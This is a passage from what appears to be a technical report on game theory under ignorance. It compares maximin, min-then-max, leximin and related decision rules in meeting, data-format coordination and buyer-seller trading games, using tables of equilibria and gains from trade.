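| {L, R, RR} | LL and L to L; R to R; RR to RR | 6/16 |
| {LL, L, R, RR} | everyone stays put | 4/16 |

The last column only counts pairs. It doesn't give the probability of a meeting, which the players have no way to judge.

### Fifteen equilibria and no way to choose

Min-then-max cuts the number of equilibria from 63,508 to 15 and removes all the perverse ones. But it gives the players no reason to expect one of the 15 over another, and they meet in every case only if both expect the same single place.

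By maximin, and so by both refined rules, every type is better off in any of the four single-place equilibria than in any of the other 11, because only a single-place equilibrium guarantees a meeting. Even a player who starts at LL does better by this standard if everyone goes to RR than if the players divide between LL and RR. The types disagree about which single place to use, because each would pick its own starting point.

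Other equilibrium concepts for uncertain games also leave open which equilibrium the agents will play. *Non-Cooperative Games with Uncertainty* (2025) derives each player's prior as part of the equilibrium. When the unknown quantities have little effect on payoffs, the result is practically an ordinary equilibrium, and a coordination game has several.

Uncertainty about types makes the problem worse. Nehama shows that adding possible types to a min-then-max coordination game never removes a meeting set. At least one type of each player must favour each place in the set, and those types still do when others are added. If both players were known to start at L, only the four single-place sets would be equilibria. If each might start at L or R, there would be seven, because the two types would go to different places in {LL, RR}, {L, R} and {L, RR}. With all four starting points possible, there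 are 15. The single-place equilibria remain in all three cases, but the players can miss each other in every equilibrium that the uncertainty adds.

The test also implies that each player must have at least as many types as a meeting set has places. So if everyone knew where one of the two players started, all 11 of the larger sets would fail, because that player would have a single destination and the other would go there from any starting point. Nehama also shows that every non-empty subset of a meeting set is a meeting set, and that a set remains an equilibrium if someone builds a fifth place on the street or the players change their minds about places outside the set.

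Ignorance doesn't add equilibria so predictably in every model. Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji (2020), in *Incomplete Information Games with Ambiguity Averse Players*, studied players who have beliefs about which probabilities are correct and dislike being unsure. With those beliefs fixed, a stronger dislike could add equilibria, remove them, or replace some with others. They varied the players' attitude to uncertainty, whereas Nehama varied how many types are possible.

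### What a shared map rules out

Agents that know nothing about each other's starting points may still know the layout of the street. Preferences are *single-peaked* along a line if each player has an ideal place and, of any two places on the same side of that place, prefers the nearer one. Nehama works out two cases.

Suppose everyone knows each player's ideal place but not how that player compares places on opposite sides of it. An equilibrium then uses either one place or two, and if it uses two, one is to the left of everybody's ideal and the other is to the right. If it used two places on the same side of some player's ideal, no type of that player would go to the farther one. So if the players' ideals are L and R, the only possible pair is {LL, RR}, which contains nobody's ideal.

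In the other case, everyone ranks places by distance and only the starting points are uncertain, as in the street example. Each place in a meeting set has a catchment area, which is the set of points closer to it than to any other place in the meeting set. Each player must have a possible starting point in every catchment area. If player 1 might start at LL or L and player 2 at R or RR, no boundary between catchment areas can separate LL from L and also R from RR. Only the single-place equilibria are left, even though neither player knows exactly where the other is.

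### Leximin keeps only even divisions

Nehama doesn't work out the leximin equilibria of this game, so the following calculation is new. As in the concert example, a leximin player minimises the number of types it could miss. It therefore goes wherever most of the counterpart's types go, however long the walk, and uses its own ranking only to break ties.

If more of player 1's types went to one place in a meeting set than to another, player 2 would never go to the less popular one. So in a leximin equilibrium, each type must go to its favourite place in the set, and each player's types must divide equally among the places. Eight of the 15 sets meet this condition: the four single places, {LL, RR}, {L, R}, {L, RR} and the full set. No set of three does, because four types can't divide equally among three places.

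Leximin keeps the sets of two places in which 8 pairs meet and rejects those in which 10 do. This pattern is general because, for a given number of places, an equal division produces the fewest meetings. But leximin players who expected an unequal division wouldn't stay with it. In {LL, L}, three of the counterpart's types go to L, so a leximin player goes there even from LL. If both players respond this way, they always meet.

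Splitting one type into two can break the equal divisions, so Nehama's objection to leximin applies again. If we split type R into two subtypes that both prefer RR to LL, then in the {LL, RR} equilibrium two of the counterpart's types go to LL and three go to RR, so a leximin player who starts at LL would walk 27 to RR. {LL, RR} is therefore no longer an equilibrium under leximin, and neither is any other set of more than one place, because five types can't divide equally among two, three or four places. Min-then-max still has all 15 equilibria.

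The two subtypes could differ in their preferences rather than in something irrelevant like a football team. One might rank RR second and the other might rank L second, as long as both prefer RR to LL.

The number of leximin equilibria can thus fall as ignorance grows. The table assumes that both players have the same possible types.

| Possible starting points | Meeting sets under min-then-max | Meeting sets under leximin |
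|---|---|---|
| L | 4 | 4 |
| L, R | 7 | 7 |
| LL, L, R | 11 | 6 |
| LL, L, R, RR | 15 | 8 |
| LL, L, R (two subtypes), RR | 15 | 4 |

Only the single-place equilibria remain in the last row, which helps leximin players meet if both list the same types, as Nehama's model assumes. Those who had expected {LL, RR} would all go to RR after the split, and so would always meet. But suppose player 1 splits its counterpart's type R while player 2 splits its counterpart's type L, and each expects the other to follow the {LL, RR} plan. Player 1 then goes to RR from every starting point, player 2 goes to LL from every starting point, and they never meet. Two agents from different developers could easily describe each other this differently. Min-then-max players would be unaffected, because splitting a type doesn't change which places the counterpart might go to.

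### If the agents may randomise

All these equilibria require each type to pick one place rather than randomise. Most of them disappear if payoffs are numbers and the players can randomise. Nehama doesn't make this short calculation for the street.

Suppose a miss is worth 0, a meeting is worth 30 minus the distance walked, and the players follow the {LL, RR} equilibrium. For a player who starts at LL, a meeting there is worth 30 and a meeting at RR is worth 3. Choosing either destination with certainty has a worst-case payoff of 0. If the player goes to LL with probability 1/11 and to RR with probability 10/11, its expected payoff is 30/11, or about 2.7, against every type of counterpart. This mixture is strictly better under maximin and both refined rules.

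The same argument applies to every set with more than one place. Any mixture that gives each place in the set some probability has a positive worst case, while every single destination has a worst case of 0. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) contains a related result for a simpler game, in which a match on any of *n* options gives a payoff of 1 and a mismatch gives 0. Choosing uniformly at random in that game guarantees an expected payoff of 1/*n*, whatever the other player does.

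When agents can randomise, 11 of the 15 min-then-max equilibria fail and only the single-place ones survive. Under plain maximin, four of the 63,508 equilibria without randomising remain, because every pair of plans that uses several places depended on a tie that randomising breaks. This fits a finding by Hanany and colleagues that a dislike of uncertainty doesn't change the set of equilibria if players may hold any beliefs, including different ones. It does add equilibria if the analysis excludes randomising from both the players' plans and their possible deviations.

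Randomising also creates new equilibria, at least under plain maximin. Suppose each type mixes between LL and RR so that its expected payoff is the same at either place. The probabilities of going to LL are then 1/11 from LL, 13/33 from L, 2/3 from R and 10/11 from RR. This is a maximin equilibrium because no type can improve its worst case. The result is strange, since two players who both start at LL meet about 83% of the time, nearly always at RR, at the far end of the street. Both refined rules reject this equilibrium because a player who starts at LL would stay there. Always staying has the same worst case as the mixture and better payoffs against every other type.

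How much randomising helps depends on how an agent evaluates a mixture. The calculation above averages over the agent's coin flip for each type of counterpart, then takes the worst case across types. An agent could instead take the worst case after each result of the flip. It could miss its counterpart whichever way the coin lands, so the mixture is worth 0. Akita and Nakamura (2025) build a theory around this difference in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*. In their model, people may like a coin flip that comes after the uncertain state is settled, because it evens out their payoffs across states. They dislike a flip that comes first, because it only adds to the uncertain events that matter to them.

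In an experiment with a different bet, people's choices depended on which way of thinking had just been explained to them. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, let participants choose between a bet with a 49% chance of winning and a bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with unknown proportions of green and yellow balls. Some participants could also flip a coin to choose between green and yellow, which gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

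| Explanation shown | Chose the coin | Chose the 49% bet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 37% |
| Chance of winning for each colour of ball | 67% | 29% |
| Chance of winning for each side of the coin | 41% | 41% |
| Both | 55% | 23% |

Each group had only 44 to 56 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, many people saw the coin's advantage only after someone had gone through it colour by colour.

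The experimenters carried out the coin bet themselves, which avoided the problem that an agent flipping its own coin may not want to act on the result. Once the coin picks RR, a player on the street again has a single destination with a worst case of 0, and by its own rule it would rather flip again. In Kuzmics and colleagues' account, the person keeps flipping and may end up with the bet they were trying to avoid. A software agent could avoid this by letting a random number generator trigger the action directly. Without some such commitment, the equilibria with several places are harder to dismiss.

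### A game with no equilibrium

Every coordination game has a min-then-max equilibrium, because the players can always all go to the same place. Other games may have none, even if players randomise. In Nehama's example, player 1 chooses between a safe and a risky action, and player 2 chooses whether to enter or stay out. Player 2 is either type A or type B, and player 1 doesn't know which.

| Actions | Player 1's payoff | Type A's payoff | Type B's payoff |
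|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe, enter | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Risky, stay out | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Risky, enter | 1 | −2 | −1 |

If player 1 always plays safe, both types enter and it would do better taking the risk, but if it always takes the risk, both types stay out and it would do better playing safe. Plain maximin has one equilibrium, in which player 1 takes the risk a third of the time, type A enters half the time and type B always enters. The risky action then has an expected payoff of 0 against type A and 1 against type B, while the safe action has 0 against both. Both actions have a worst case of 0, so a maximin player is willing to mix them.

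A min-then-max player would take the risky action every time, because that action has the better best case. Both types would then stay out, and the plan would fail. Nehama shows that no other plan works either. Leximin agrees with min-then-max when there are only two states, so it has no equilibrium here either.

Nehama proves that under plain maximin, every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise, and that finding one is as hard, in the worst case, as finding an ordinary equilibrium in a game without ignorance. The proof requires that a player's best responses not jump when the others change their behaviour slightly, but under min-then-max they can. For example, player 1's best response is to take the risk if type A enters exactly half the time, but to play safe if type A enters even slightly less often.

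The proof also requires that any mixture of two best responses is a best response, and min-then-max can violate this too. Against three possible types, it ranks payoffs of (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 1) equally. It ranks an even mixture of the two, (0, 1.5, 1.5), lower because the best payoff falls from 2 to 1.5. Leximin ranks the mixture higher because the second-worst payoff rises from 1 to 1.5.

A milder kind of caution can keep the guarantee. In *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025), each agent guards against the worst behaviour within an adjustable range around the others' equilibrium behaviour. The resulting equilibria exist under the same conditions as ordinary ones, and in the paper's experiments they often gave the players higher payoffs. Each agent is uncertain about how far the others will stray from a known pattern of play, so it needs a fairly good idea of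 their behaviour to begin with.

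## What happens when the counterpart's action is unknown too?

Every equilibrium in Nehama's model, including those on the street, requires each player to know what every type of the other player would do. Two strangers would struggle to learn this.

This knowledge could come from a mediator who proposed a plan to both players or from a long history of play. Two agents that meet only once have neither, so each has to allow for every action its counterpart could take.

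### All the rules lead to the favourite place

In the format game, the columns now stand for the counterpart's possible actions instead of its possible types. An agent that favours CSV faces these payoffs:

| The agent's choice | Counterpart chooses CSV | Counterpart chooses JSON | Counterpart chooses XML |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSV | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| JSON | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| XML | 0 | 0 | 1 |

More generally, suppose there are *m* places, a meeting at place *a* is worth *v*(*a*) > 0, and a miss is worth 0. One place, *f*, is worth more to the agent than any other. The row for each place then contains *v*(*a*) once and 0 everywhere else. An agent that can't randomise goes to *f* under five different rules:

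- **Min-then-max.** Every worst payoff is 0, so the agent compares best payoffs, and *v*(*f*) is the highest.
- **Leximin.** Every sorted list has *m* − 1 zeros followed by *v*(*a*), so the last position decides in favour of *f*.
- **Hurwicz.** The score of each place is α*v*(*a*), which is highest at *f* for any optimism α above 0. With α = 0 the rule is plain maximin and every place ties.
- **Equal probabilities.** The expected payoff of each place is *v*(*a*)/*m*, which is highest at *f*.
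- **Minimax regret.** Regret is the best payoff available in a state minus the payoff the agent gets, and the agent minimises its largest possible regret. If it goes to *a* and the counterpart goes to *b*, its regret is *v*(*b*). The largest regret from going anywhere other than *f* is therefore *v*(*f*), while the largest regret from going to *f* is only the second-highest value.

Two such agents meet exactly when their favourites coincide, even if each follows a different rule from this list. On the street, everyone stays put, so 4 of the 16 pairs of starting points lead to a meeting. This outcome is also the equilibrium that uses all four places, which has the fewest meetings of the 15 equilibria. If player 1 could start only at LL or L and player 2 only at R or RR, they would never meet.

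The proof doesn't use the counterpart's preferences, so once the counterpart's action is unknown, not knowing its goals does no further harm. An agent that learned that its counterpart favours JSON would still choose CSV, unless it also had some idea of how that preference affects what the counterpart does.

The proof counts each of the counterpart's actions as one state. Splitting an action into several states, one for each possible reason behind it, can change the choice under leximin and under the equal-probabilities rule, but not under the other three rules.

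### What randomising changes

Now suppose there are only two formats, CSV and JSON, and the agents may randomise. The maximin mixture is the same as when only types were unknown. An agent chooses its favourite format with probability 1/3, which gives it an expected payoff of 2/3 whatever the counterpart does. Any other mixture has a lower worst case, so there is no tie to break, and both refined rules choose this mixture too.

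How well this works depends on whether the agents' favourites are opposed or shared.

| How both agents choose | Probability of own favourite | Opposed favourites: chance of a match | Opposed favourites: payoff to each | Shared favourite: chance of a match | Shared favourite: payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite for certain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Randomised maximin | 1/3 | 4/9 | 2/3 | 5/9 | 2/3 |
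| Randomised minimax regret | 2/3 | 4/9 | 2/3 | 5/9 | 1 |
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) gives the same maximin payoff of 2/3 for the game with opposed favourites. For a shared-favourite game with doubled payoffs, it gives 4/3, which is again 2/3 on the scale used here.

Randomised maximin thus helps the agents when their favourites are opposed, but when they share a favourite it loses them two-thirds of the payoff they would get by choosing it. Each agent leans towards the format it likes less, to protect itself against a counterpart that always chooses that format, so agents with the same favourite both lean away from it. Agents that always chose their favourites would do better on average than randomised maximin agents if their favourites coincided in more than a third of encounters.

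Even two agents that ignored their preferences and flipped fair coins would each get 3/4 on average, more than they would get from randomised maximin in either game. But a coin-flipper loses maximin's guarantee, because it expects only 1/2 against a counterpart that always chooses the format the coin-flipper likes less.

The other rules no longer agree once agents can randomise. An agent that assumes equal probabilities still always chooses its favourite, as does one using the Hurwicz rule with α above 1/3. With α below 1/3, the Hurwicz agent uses the maximin mixture.

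### Can an agent work out what its counterpart will do?

An agent might narrow down its counterpart's possible actions by reasoning about the counterpart, without assigning probabilities to those actions. The proposals for doing this all require the agent to know something about its counterpart.

Guarino and Ziegler (2022), in *Optimism and pessimism in strategic interactions under ignorance*, represent a belief as the set of actions that a player thinks the others might take. They assume that players know how the others rank the outcomes. Each player applies maximin to its set, believes that the others do likewise, believes that the others believe this, and so on. The procedure that follows from these assumptions is *Wald rationalizability*:

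1. Start with all the actions of every player.
2. Keep an action only if it is a maximin choice for at least one non-empty set of the others' remaining actions.
3. Repeat until no more actions drop out.

In the paper's main example, which has three actions per player, this removes one action from one player and none from the other. In a coordination game it removes nothing. If an agent is sure its counterpart will choose CSV, its maximin choice is CSV, and the same goes for JSON, so both formats survive. The procedure shows which choices some belief could justify, but it doesn't give the agent that belief.

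Optimism doesn't help either. Guarino and Ziegler also study players who look only at the best outcome in their set, and both actions survive for each player when favourites are opposed. They compare this with a model by Yildiz (2007), in which wishful thinkers can't rule out what actually happens. That model excludes the outcome in which each player defers to the other's favourite but allows the one in which each insists on its own, so the players can still fail to coordinate.

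Mass (2020), in *Strategies under Strategic Uncertainty*, assumes more and sometimes gets a definite answer. Under the *rational maximin criterion*, a player first discards every action that common knowledge of rationality rules out, then applies maximin to what is left. A rational player here is one who maximises expected payoff given some conjecture about what the others will do.

Mass's example has a sender who leaves a package at A, B or C, and a receiver who sends one or two drivers to collect it. Suppose that collection is worth 10 to each of them, a driver costs the receiver 1 for A or B, and a driver to C costs 12. (Mass states the example with general costs, and these numbers satisfy its conditions.)

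| Receiver sends drivers to | Package at A | Package at B | Package at C | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 9 | −1 | −1 |
| A and B | 8 | 8 | −2 | −2 |
| C | −12 | −12 | −2 | −12 |

Plain maximin leaves A and B tied and rules out sending drivers to both, because the package might be at C. But a driver to C costs more than the package is worth, so a rational receiver never sends one. The sender can work this out and never leaves the package there. Once C is eliminated, sending drivers to both A and B guarantees a payoff of 8, and the receiver always gets the package.

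This works because one place is a bad choice for the receiver whatever the sender does, and because the receiver can cover both of the others. Neither is true in the format game. Each format is the best reply to itself, so assuming the agents are rational doesn't rule out any format, and they are left with plain maximin. Under maximin the formats tie, unless the agents may randomise, in which case they use the mixture that yields 2/3.

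Rational maximin also requires known probabilities for the counterpart's type, which agents lack under type ambiguity. In Mass's simplest auction, each of two bidders values an item at 0 with probability *p* and at 1 otherwise, and the highest bidder pays its own bid. A bidder with value 1 can expect a payoff of *p* by bidding nothing, since it would then beat a bidder with value 0, so it would never bid more than 1 − *p*. Its rival can't calculate this limit without knowing *p*. Mass suggests that the criterion could be extended to unknown type distributions but leaves this for other work.

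### Agreements without communication

Another approach is to ask which outcome the players would settle on if they could discuss it. In *One for all, all for one*, Ismail (2020) imagines that players consider tacit agreements, which nothing forces them to keep. Each player values an agreement at the lowest payoff it could get by keeping its side, assuming the other player breaks the agreement only if doing so benefits itself. An agreement meets the *optimin criterion* if no other agreement would raise one player's value without lowering the other's.

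A player therefore needs to know the other's payoffs, to tell which breaches would be profitable. It also has to trust that the other won't harm itself just to cause harm. In Ismail's example, the two players are in the same position, with Left, Center and Right corresponding to Top, Middle and Bottom, so the table gives only the row player's payoffs:

| Row player's choice | Column player chooses Left | Column player chooses Center | Column player chooses Right |
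|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Middle | 105 | 95 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 210 | 5 |

Every action has a worst payoff of 0, so plain maximin ranks them all equally. Suppose the players agree on Top and Left. The column player could gain 5 by switching to Center, but the row player would still get 100. The column player would lose 100 by switching to Right, so the row player disregards that possibility. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed, and the agreement is worth 100 to each player. It is the only agreement that meets the criterion when players can't randomise, whereas the only equilibrium is Bottom and Right, which gives each player 5.

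Ismail doesn't consider the refined rules, which give very different results here. The row player's sorted payoffs are (0, 100, 100) for Top, (0, 95, 105) for Middle and (0, 5, 210) for Bottom. The column player has the same lists for Left, Center and Right. Two leximin players therefore choose Top and Left and get 100 each, without knowing anything about each other's payoffs. Two min-then-max players choose Bottom and Right because each could yield 210, and they get 5 each.

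When the agents in the format game have opposed favourites, optimin doesn't determine which format to use. A match on CSV is worth 2 to one agent and 1 to the other, a match on JSON is worth the reverse, and both agreements meet the criterion. When the agents share a favourite, optimin selects it, but agents that can't randomise would have chosen it anyway, without the knowledge that optimin requires.

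### Why two identical places defeat pure reasoning

In *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions*, Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2017) study how far players can coordinate by reasoning alone. They consider the most favorable case, in which all the players win or lose together. The players know which combinations of choices win and believe that they share the goal of winning, but they have no conventions and cannot communicate.

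Worst-case rules can sometimes coordinate agents even when none of them knows what the others will do. In one example, three robbers have to choose separately between a bakery's front door and its basement. Casper has the crowbar that opens the door, Jonathan has the lantern they need in the basement, and Jesper has the ladder they need in either case. They win if Jesper and Casper both go to the door or if Jesper and Jonathan both go to the basement. Casper can only help at the door and Jonathan can only help in the basement, so if each goes where he can help, they win wherever Jesper goes.

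Players can also use symmetry. If two groups of options are indistinguishable and a third option stands alone, players should avoid both groups and take the third option. But such principles can conflict. Suppose each player has three options. One option wins only if the other player picks its single partner, and either of the other two wins if the other player picks either of two partners. A player could choose from the pair because it offers more ways to win, or choose the lone option because it is unique, and the players lose if they reason differently.

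If two players must choose between two identical meeting places, no rule that ignores names can guarantee that they meet. Such a rule has to treat the places alike, so if it permits one it also permits the other, and both players can follow it and still go to different places. Goranko and colleagues generalise this into an exact test of which win-or-lose games no such rule can solve.

The argument also applies when the agents have opposite favourites, a case their model doesn't cover. If we swap the two agents and also swap CSV and JSON, the game stays the same. A rule that ignores names can tell both agents to choose their own favourite or both to choose the other's, and either way they fail to match. If it leaves the choice open, they may still fail. Complete knowledge of each other's preferences therefore can't guarantee a match. If the rule has each agent randomise, choosing its own favourite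 with probability *p*, they match with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one-half.

To do better, the agents need something that distinguishes one agent or one format from the other, such as a convention or a focal point.

### When mutual caution beats every equilibrium

Hargreaves Heap and Seven make the strongest case for maximin as a way of playing games, by looking at what players actually receive when they both use it, which can be far more than either is guaranteed. In one of their examples, both players face the same table, which ranks a player's own outcomes from 1 (worst) to 9 (best):

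| Player's choice | Other player chooses x | Other player chooses y | Other player chooses z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| y | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| z | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The worst outcomes of x, y and z are 1, 3 and 4, so two maximin players both choose z and get 6 each. In the only equilibrium without randomising, both players choose y and get 5 each. If a player knows that its counterpart will choose z, its best reply is x, which gives it 7, still less than the counterpart's 8.

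The paper's economic examples show why this can happen. In one, two rivals each divide 100 units of resources between arms and production, then split the total output in proportion to their arms. In equilibrium, each spends 50 on arms and receives 50. A maximin player assumes that its rival will spend everything on arms, which would make its own arms less worthwhile, so it spends only about 41. When both players are this pessimistic, both arm less and each receives about 59.

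In another game, two players invest in protecting a system they share. Equilibrium players rely partly on each other and invest too little. A maximin player assumes it will get no help, so it invests more. Two maximin players both do better than equilibrium players as long as protection is worth less than about 78% of the marginal cost of full protection. Above that threshold, they invest too much and the equilibria are better.

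Hargreaves Heap and Seven also work out when such games exist, assuming players can randomise. Mutual maximin can give both players more than every equilibrium only if each player has at least two actions and at least one player has three or more. Apart from a negligible set of exceptions, the advantage persists under small changes in the payoffs.

They obtain further results by adding amounts to a player's payoffs that depend only on what the other player does. These additions don't change anyone's best reply, so the equilibria stay the same, but they can change the maximin choices and the resulting payoffs. For any equilibrium, suitable additions make each player's maximin guarantee equal to their payoff in that equilibrium. If the players have enough actions and every equilibrium requires both to randomise, other additions make both players better off when they both play maximin than in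 any equilibrium.

The advantage is rare in the one large family of games that they count. There are 60,480 distinct symmetric games with three actions in which each player ranks all nine outcomes without ties, and 56,000 of these have at least one equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Mutual maximin is better for both players than every such equilibrium in 1.83% of the 56,000 games, while at least one such equilibrium is better for both players than mutual maximin in 54.25%. The comparison is less lopsided in games with exactly one such equilibrium. Mutual maximin coincides with it in 72.72% of those games, does better in 3.86% and does worse in 23.42%.

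Meeting games can't be among the favourable cases, however many places they have. Meeting at a player's favourite place is an equilibrium and gives that player the highest payoff in the game, so mutual maximin can't give that player more than every equilibrium does.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven also defend maximin on the grounds that players who aim for an equilibrium may aim for different ones. In one of their games with two equilibria, players who choose at random between the two equilibrium actions average 1.75 each, while maximin guarantees each of them 2. But in the format game, two players who flip coins do better than two who use maximin.

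## Do the refined rules let a buyer and a seller trade?

A buyer and a seller have to settle on a price, much as two agents have to settle on a format, but their prices don't need to match exactly. A buyer who offers more than the seller asks can still buy.

### The sealed-bid game

Nehama applies min-then-max to a one-shot game between a seller who owns one item and a buyer who might want it. Each player knows what the item is worth to itself, but only the range of what it might be worth to the other.

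1. At the same time, the seller names an ask and the buyer names a bid. Either can stay out instead.
2. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at a price between the two, such as the midpoint. The buyer gets its value minus the price, and the seller gets the price minus its value.
3. Otherwise they don't trade, and both get 0.

A trade creates a gain whenever the item is worth more to the buyer than to the seller. In Nehama's example, the item is worth between 20 and 40 to the buyer and between 10 and 30 to the seller, so most but not all pairs of values allow a gain.

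### What min-then-max allows

Nehama proves that this game has only three kinds of equilibrium under min-then-max, if players don't randomise.

- *No trade*: both players stay out, whatever their values. If the other player never takes part, nothing a player does makes any difference.
- *One price*: sellers with values below some price *p* ask *p*, buyers with values above *p* bid *p*, and everyone else stays out. The price must lie between the seller's lowest possible value and the buyer's highest.
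- *Two prices*: everyone takes part. Sellers with values below a low price *L* ask *L*, and the rest ask a high price *H*. Buyers with values above *H* bid *H*, and the rest bid *L*.

In a two-price equilibrium, every buyer must be able to afford *L* and every seller must be willing to sell at *H*. Each price must also attract some types of each player. In the example, *L* can therefore be anything above 10 and up to 20, and *H* anything from 30 to just under 40. (Nehama lets a player whose value exactly equals a price choose as if it were on the profitable side, but such a player would prefer the other price, so the cut-offs here are strict.)

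Nehama chooses prices of 15 and 35. Suppose the price is the midpoint and the buyer values the item at 38. The buyer bids 35 because that bid always gets it the item and a gain of at least 3, whereas a lower bid could leave it with nothing.

A buyer with a value of 28 would lose 7 if it bid 35 and the seller asked 35. It can't lose by bidding 28 or less, but it might not trade, so all those bids have a worst payoff of 0. The best case is a seller who asks 15. Against that seller, a bid of 15 gains 13 and a bid of 20 gains 10.5, so the buyer bids 15. The seller reasons the same way, with high and low reversed.

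At most two prices can last. If sellers used three asks, a buyer whose value was above all of them would match the highest, to be sure of a trade. Every other buyer would match the lowest, to get the best price. Nobody would match the middle ask, so sellers would stop using it. If some types of seller stay out, no buyer can be sure of a trade, so every participating buyer matches the lowest ask and only one price remains.

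The formula that sets the price between bid and ask doesn't affect which equilibria exist. Randomising doesn't either, although it removed most of the equilibria on the street. A buyer with a value of 28 can't get more than 0 against a seller who asks 35, however it mixes its bids, so mixing can't improve its worst case. A buyer with a value of 38 would weaken its guarantee by sometimes bidding less than 35.

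### Taking part is not the same as trading

Nehama emphasises that two prices can get every type of buyer and seller to take part, which no single price can do in this example. But taking part does not guarantee a trade. A buyer with a value of 34 and a seller with a value of 16 could share a gain of 18, but with prices of 15 and 35, the buyer bids 15 and the seller asks 35, so they do not trade.

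Nehama doesn't calculate how much of the possible gain the players realise, so the figures below are new. They weight all pairs of values equally so that an outside observer can measure the gain, though the players don't hold this weighting as a belief. With this weighting, the possible gain averages about 10.4.

| Prices | Who takes part | Pairs that trade | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
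| 20 and 30 | Everyone | 75% | 96% |
| 25 | Buyers above 25, sellers below 25 | 56% | 81% |
| 15 and 35 | Everyone | 44% | 69% |
| 11 and 39 | Everyone | 10% | 18% |

Two prices can do better or much worse than one, depending on how far apart they are. The best pair is 20 and 30, which are as close together as the conditions allow.

The players' own rule, min-then-max, doesn't lead them to the better equilibria. Under this rule, every type of both players prefers the equilibrium with prices of 11 and 39 to the one with a single price of 25. At the single price, no buyer is sure of a trade, because sellers with values above 25 stay out. With prices of 11 and 39, buyers with values above 39 are sure of a trade, and the others can at least hope to pay 11. The rule ignores how few sellers would accept 11.

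### When the two sides expect different prices

An equilibrium assumes that both players expect the same prices, but the players in this game have no way to agree on them. Suppose the buyer follows the plan with prices of 15 and 35 while the seller follows the plan with 20 and 30. Buyers with values up to 35 bid 15, which no seller accepts. Only the 25% of buyers with values above 35 trade, and the players realise 42% of the possible gain, less than under either plan if both had followed it. They get the same 42% if they swap plans.

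When the buyer and seller each expect a single price, whether they can trade is a matter of luck. They never trade if the buyer expects 24 and the seller expects 26, but if those expectations are swapped, they trade whenever both take part.

### Leximin looks for more trades, not a better price

Nehama doesn't analyse leximin in this game, and the results here are new. Suppose a buyer values the item at 25 and faces three types of seller, who ask 10, 20 and 30. The price is again the midpoint.

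| Buyer's bid | Seller asks 10 | Seller asks 20 | Seller asks 30 | Sorted payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 15 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0, 5, 10 |
| 25 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0, 2.5, 7.5 |
| 30 | 5 | 0 | −5 | −5, 0, 5 |

A maximin buyer rejects 30 and is indifferent between the other bids. A min-then-max buyer picks 10 because that bid could gain 15. A leximin buyer picks 20 because that bid fails against only one type of seller instead of two.

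In general, a leximin buyer bids the highest ask in use below its value, and a leximin seller asks the lowest bid in use above its value. Middle prices therefore survive, and players can use any list of prices as long as some type of each player uses every price on it. With prices of 20, 25 and 30, leximin players in Nehama's example would realise 99% of the possible gain. (Leximin needs a finite list of types, so the figure assumes that the possible values are closely spaced.)

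If the lists of possible values are finite, some leximin equilibrium always captures the whole gain. Its prices can be found by putting both players' possible values in order and choosing a price wherever a seller's value comes directly before a buyer's. For example, if the seller's value could be 12, 22 or 28 and the buyer's could be 20, 25 or 35, the order is 12, 20, 22, 25, 28, 35, and prices of 16, 23 and 30 work. A buyer with a value of 25 bids 23, which sellers with values of 12 and 22 accept and a seller with a value of 28 rejects. Whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's, one of the prices lies between them, so they trade.

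Splitting a type, which reversed Alice's choice of concert under leximin, can't reverse the buyer's choice here, because a higher bid succeeds against every seller that a lower bid would, and possibly more, however many types the buyer lists. In the table, the buyer also bids 20 under the protective criterion, which ignores how often a state appears on the list.

The players also have less need to agree on prices when their lists are long. If each player's list covers the range of possible values with gaps of at most 1, the players trade whenever the gain is at least 2, even if their lists have no price in common. But a single price is also a leximin equilibrium, and the rule gives the players no reason to expect a long list.

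Plain maximin also allows full trade, but for a less reassuring reason. In Nehama's example, suppose each buyer bids its own value up to a limit of 30, and each seller asks its own value but never less than 20. This is a maximin equilibrium in which the players trade whenever there is a gain. But buyers with values below 30 bid honestly only because they are indifferent. Under min-then-max, they would all bid 20, the lowest ask.

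### Strangers who don't know each other's plans

In the meeting games, every rule led an agent to its favourite place once it didn't know what its counterpart would do. In the trading game, the rules give very different results. Suppose prices are whole numbers from 0 to 50, the buyer values the item at 30 and the seller at 15, and neither knows what price the other will name. With the midpoint price and no randomising, the rules lead to the following choices.

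| Rule | Buyer bids | Seller asks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain maximin | Anything up to 30 | Anything from 15 | Unclear |
| Min-then-max, or Hurwicz with any optimism | 0 | 50 | No trade |
| Equal probabilities, or minimax regret | About 20 | About 27 | No trade |
| Leximin | 29 | 16 | Trade at 22.5 |

Min-then-max is useless here because the buyer considers only a seller who might give the item away, and the seller considers only a buyer who might pay 50. Nehama leaves regret in trading games to future work, but by this report's calculation, minimizing regret leads to a trade only if the gain is at least about half the range of prices. Two leximin agents trade whenever the gain is 2 or more, without knowing anything about each other's values or plans.

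This works only while both players lack beliefs. Suppose the seller comes to believe that the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 40 and that the buyer will bid just below it. The seller's best ask is then about 23 instead of 16. The seller's expected gain rises from 8 to about 10.4, but it no longer sells to buyers with values below 23.

### Why beliefs get in the way of trade

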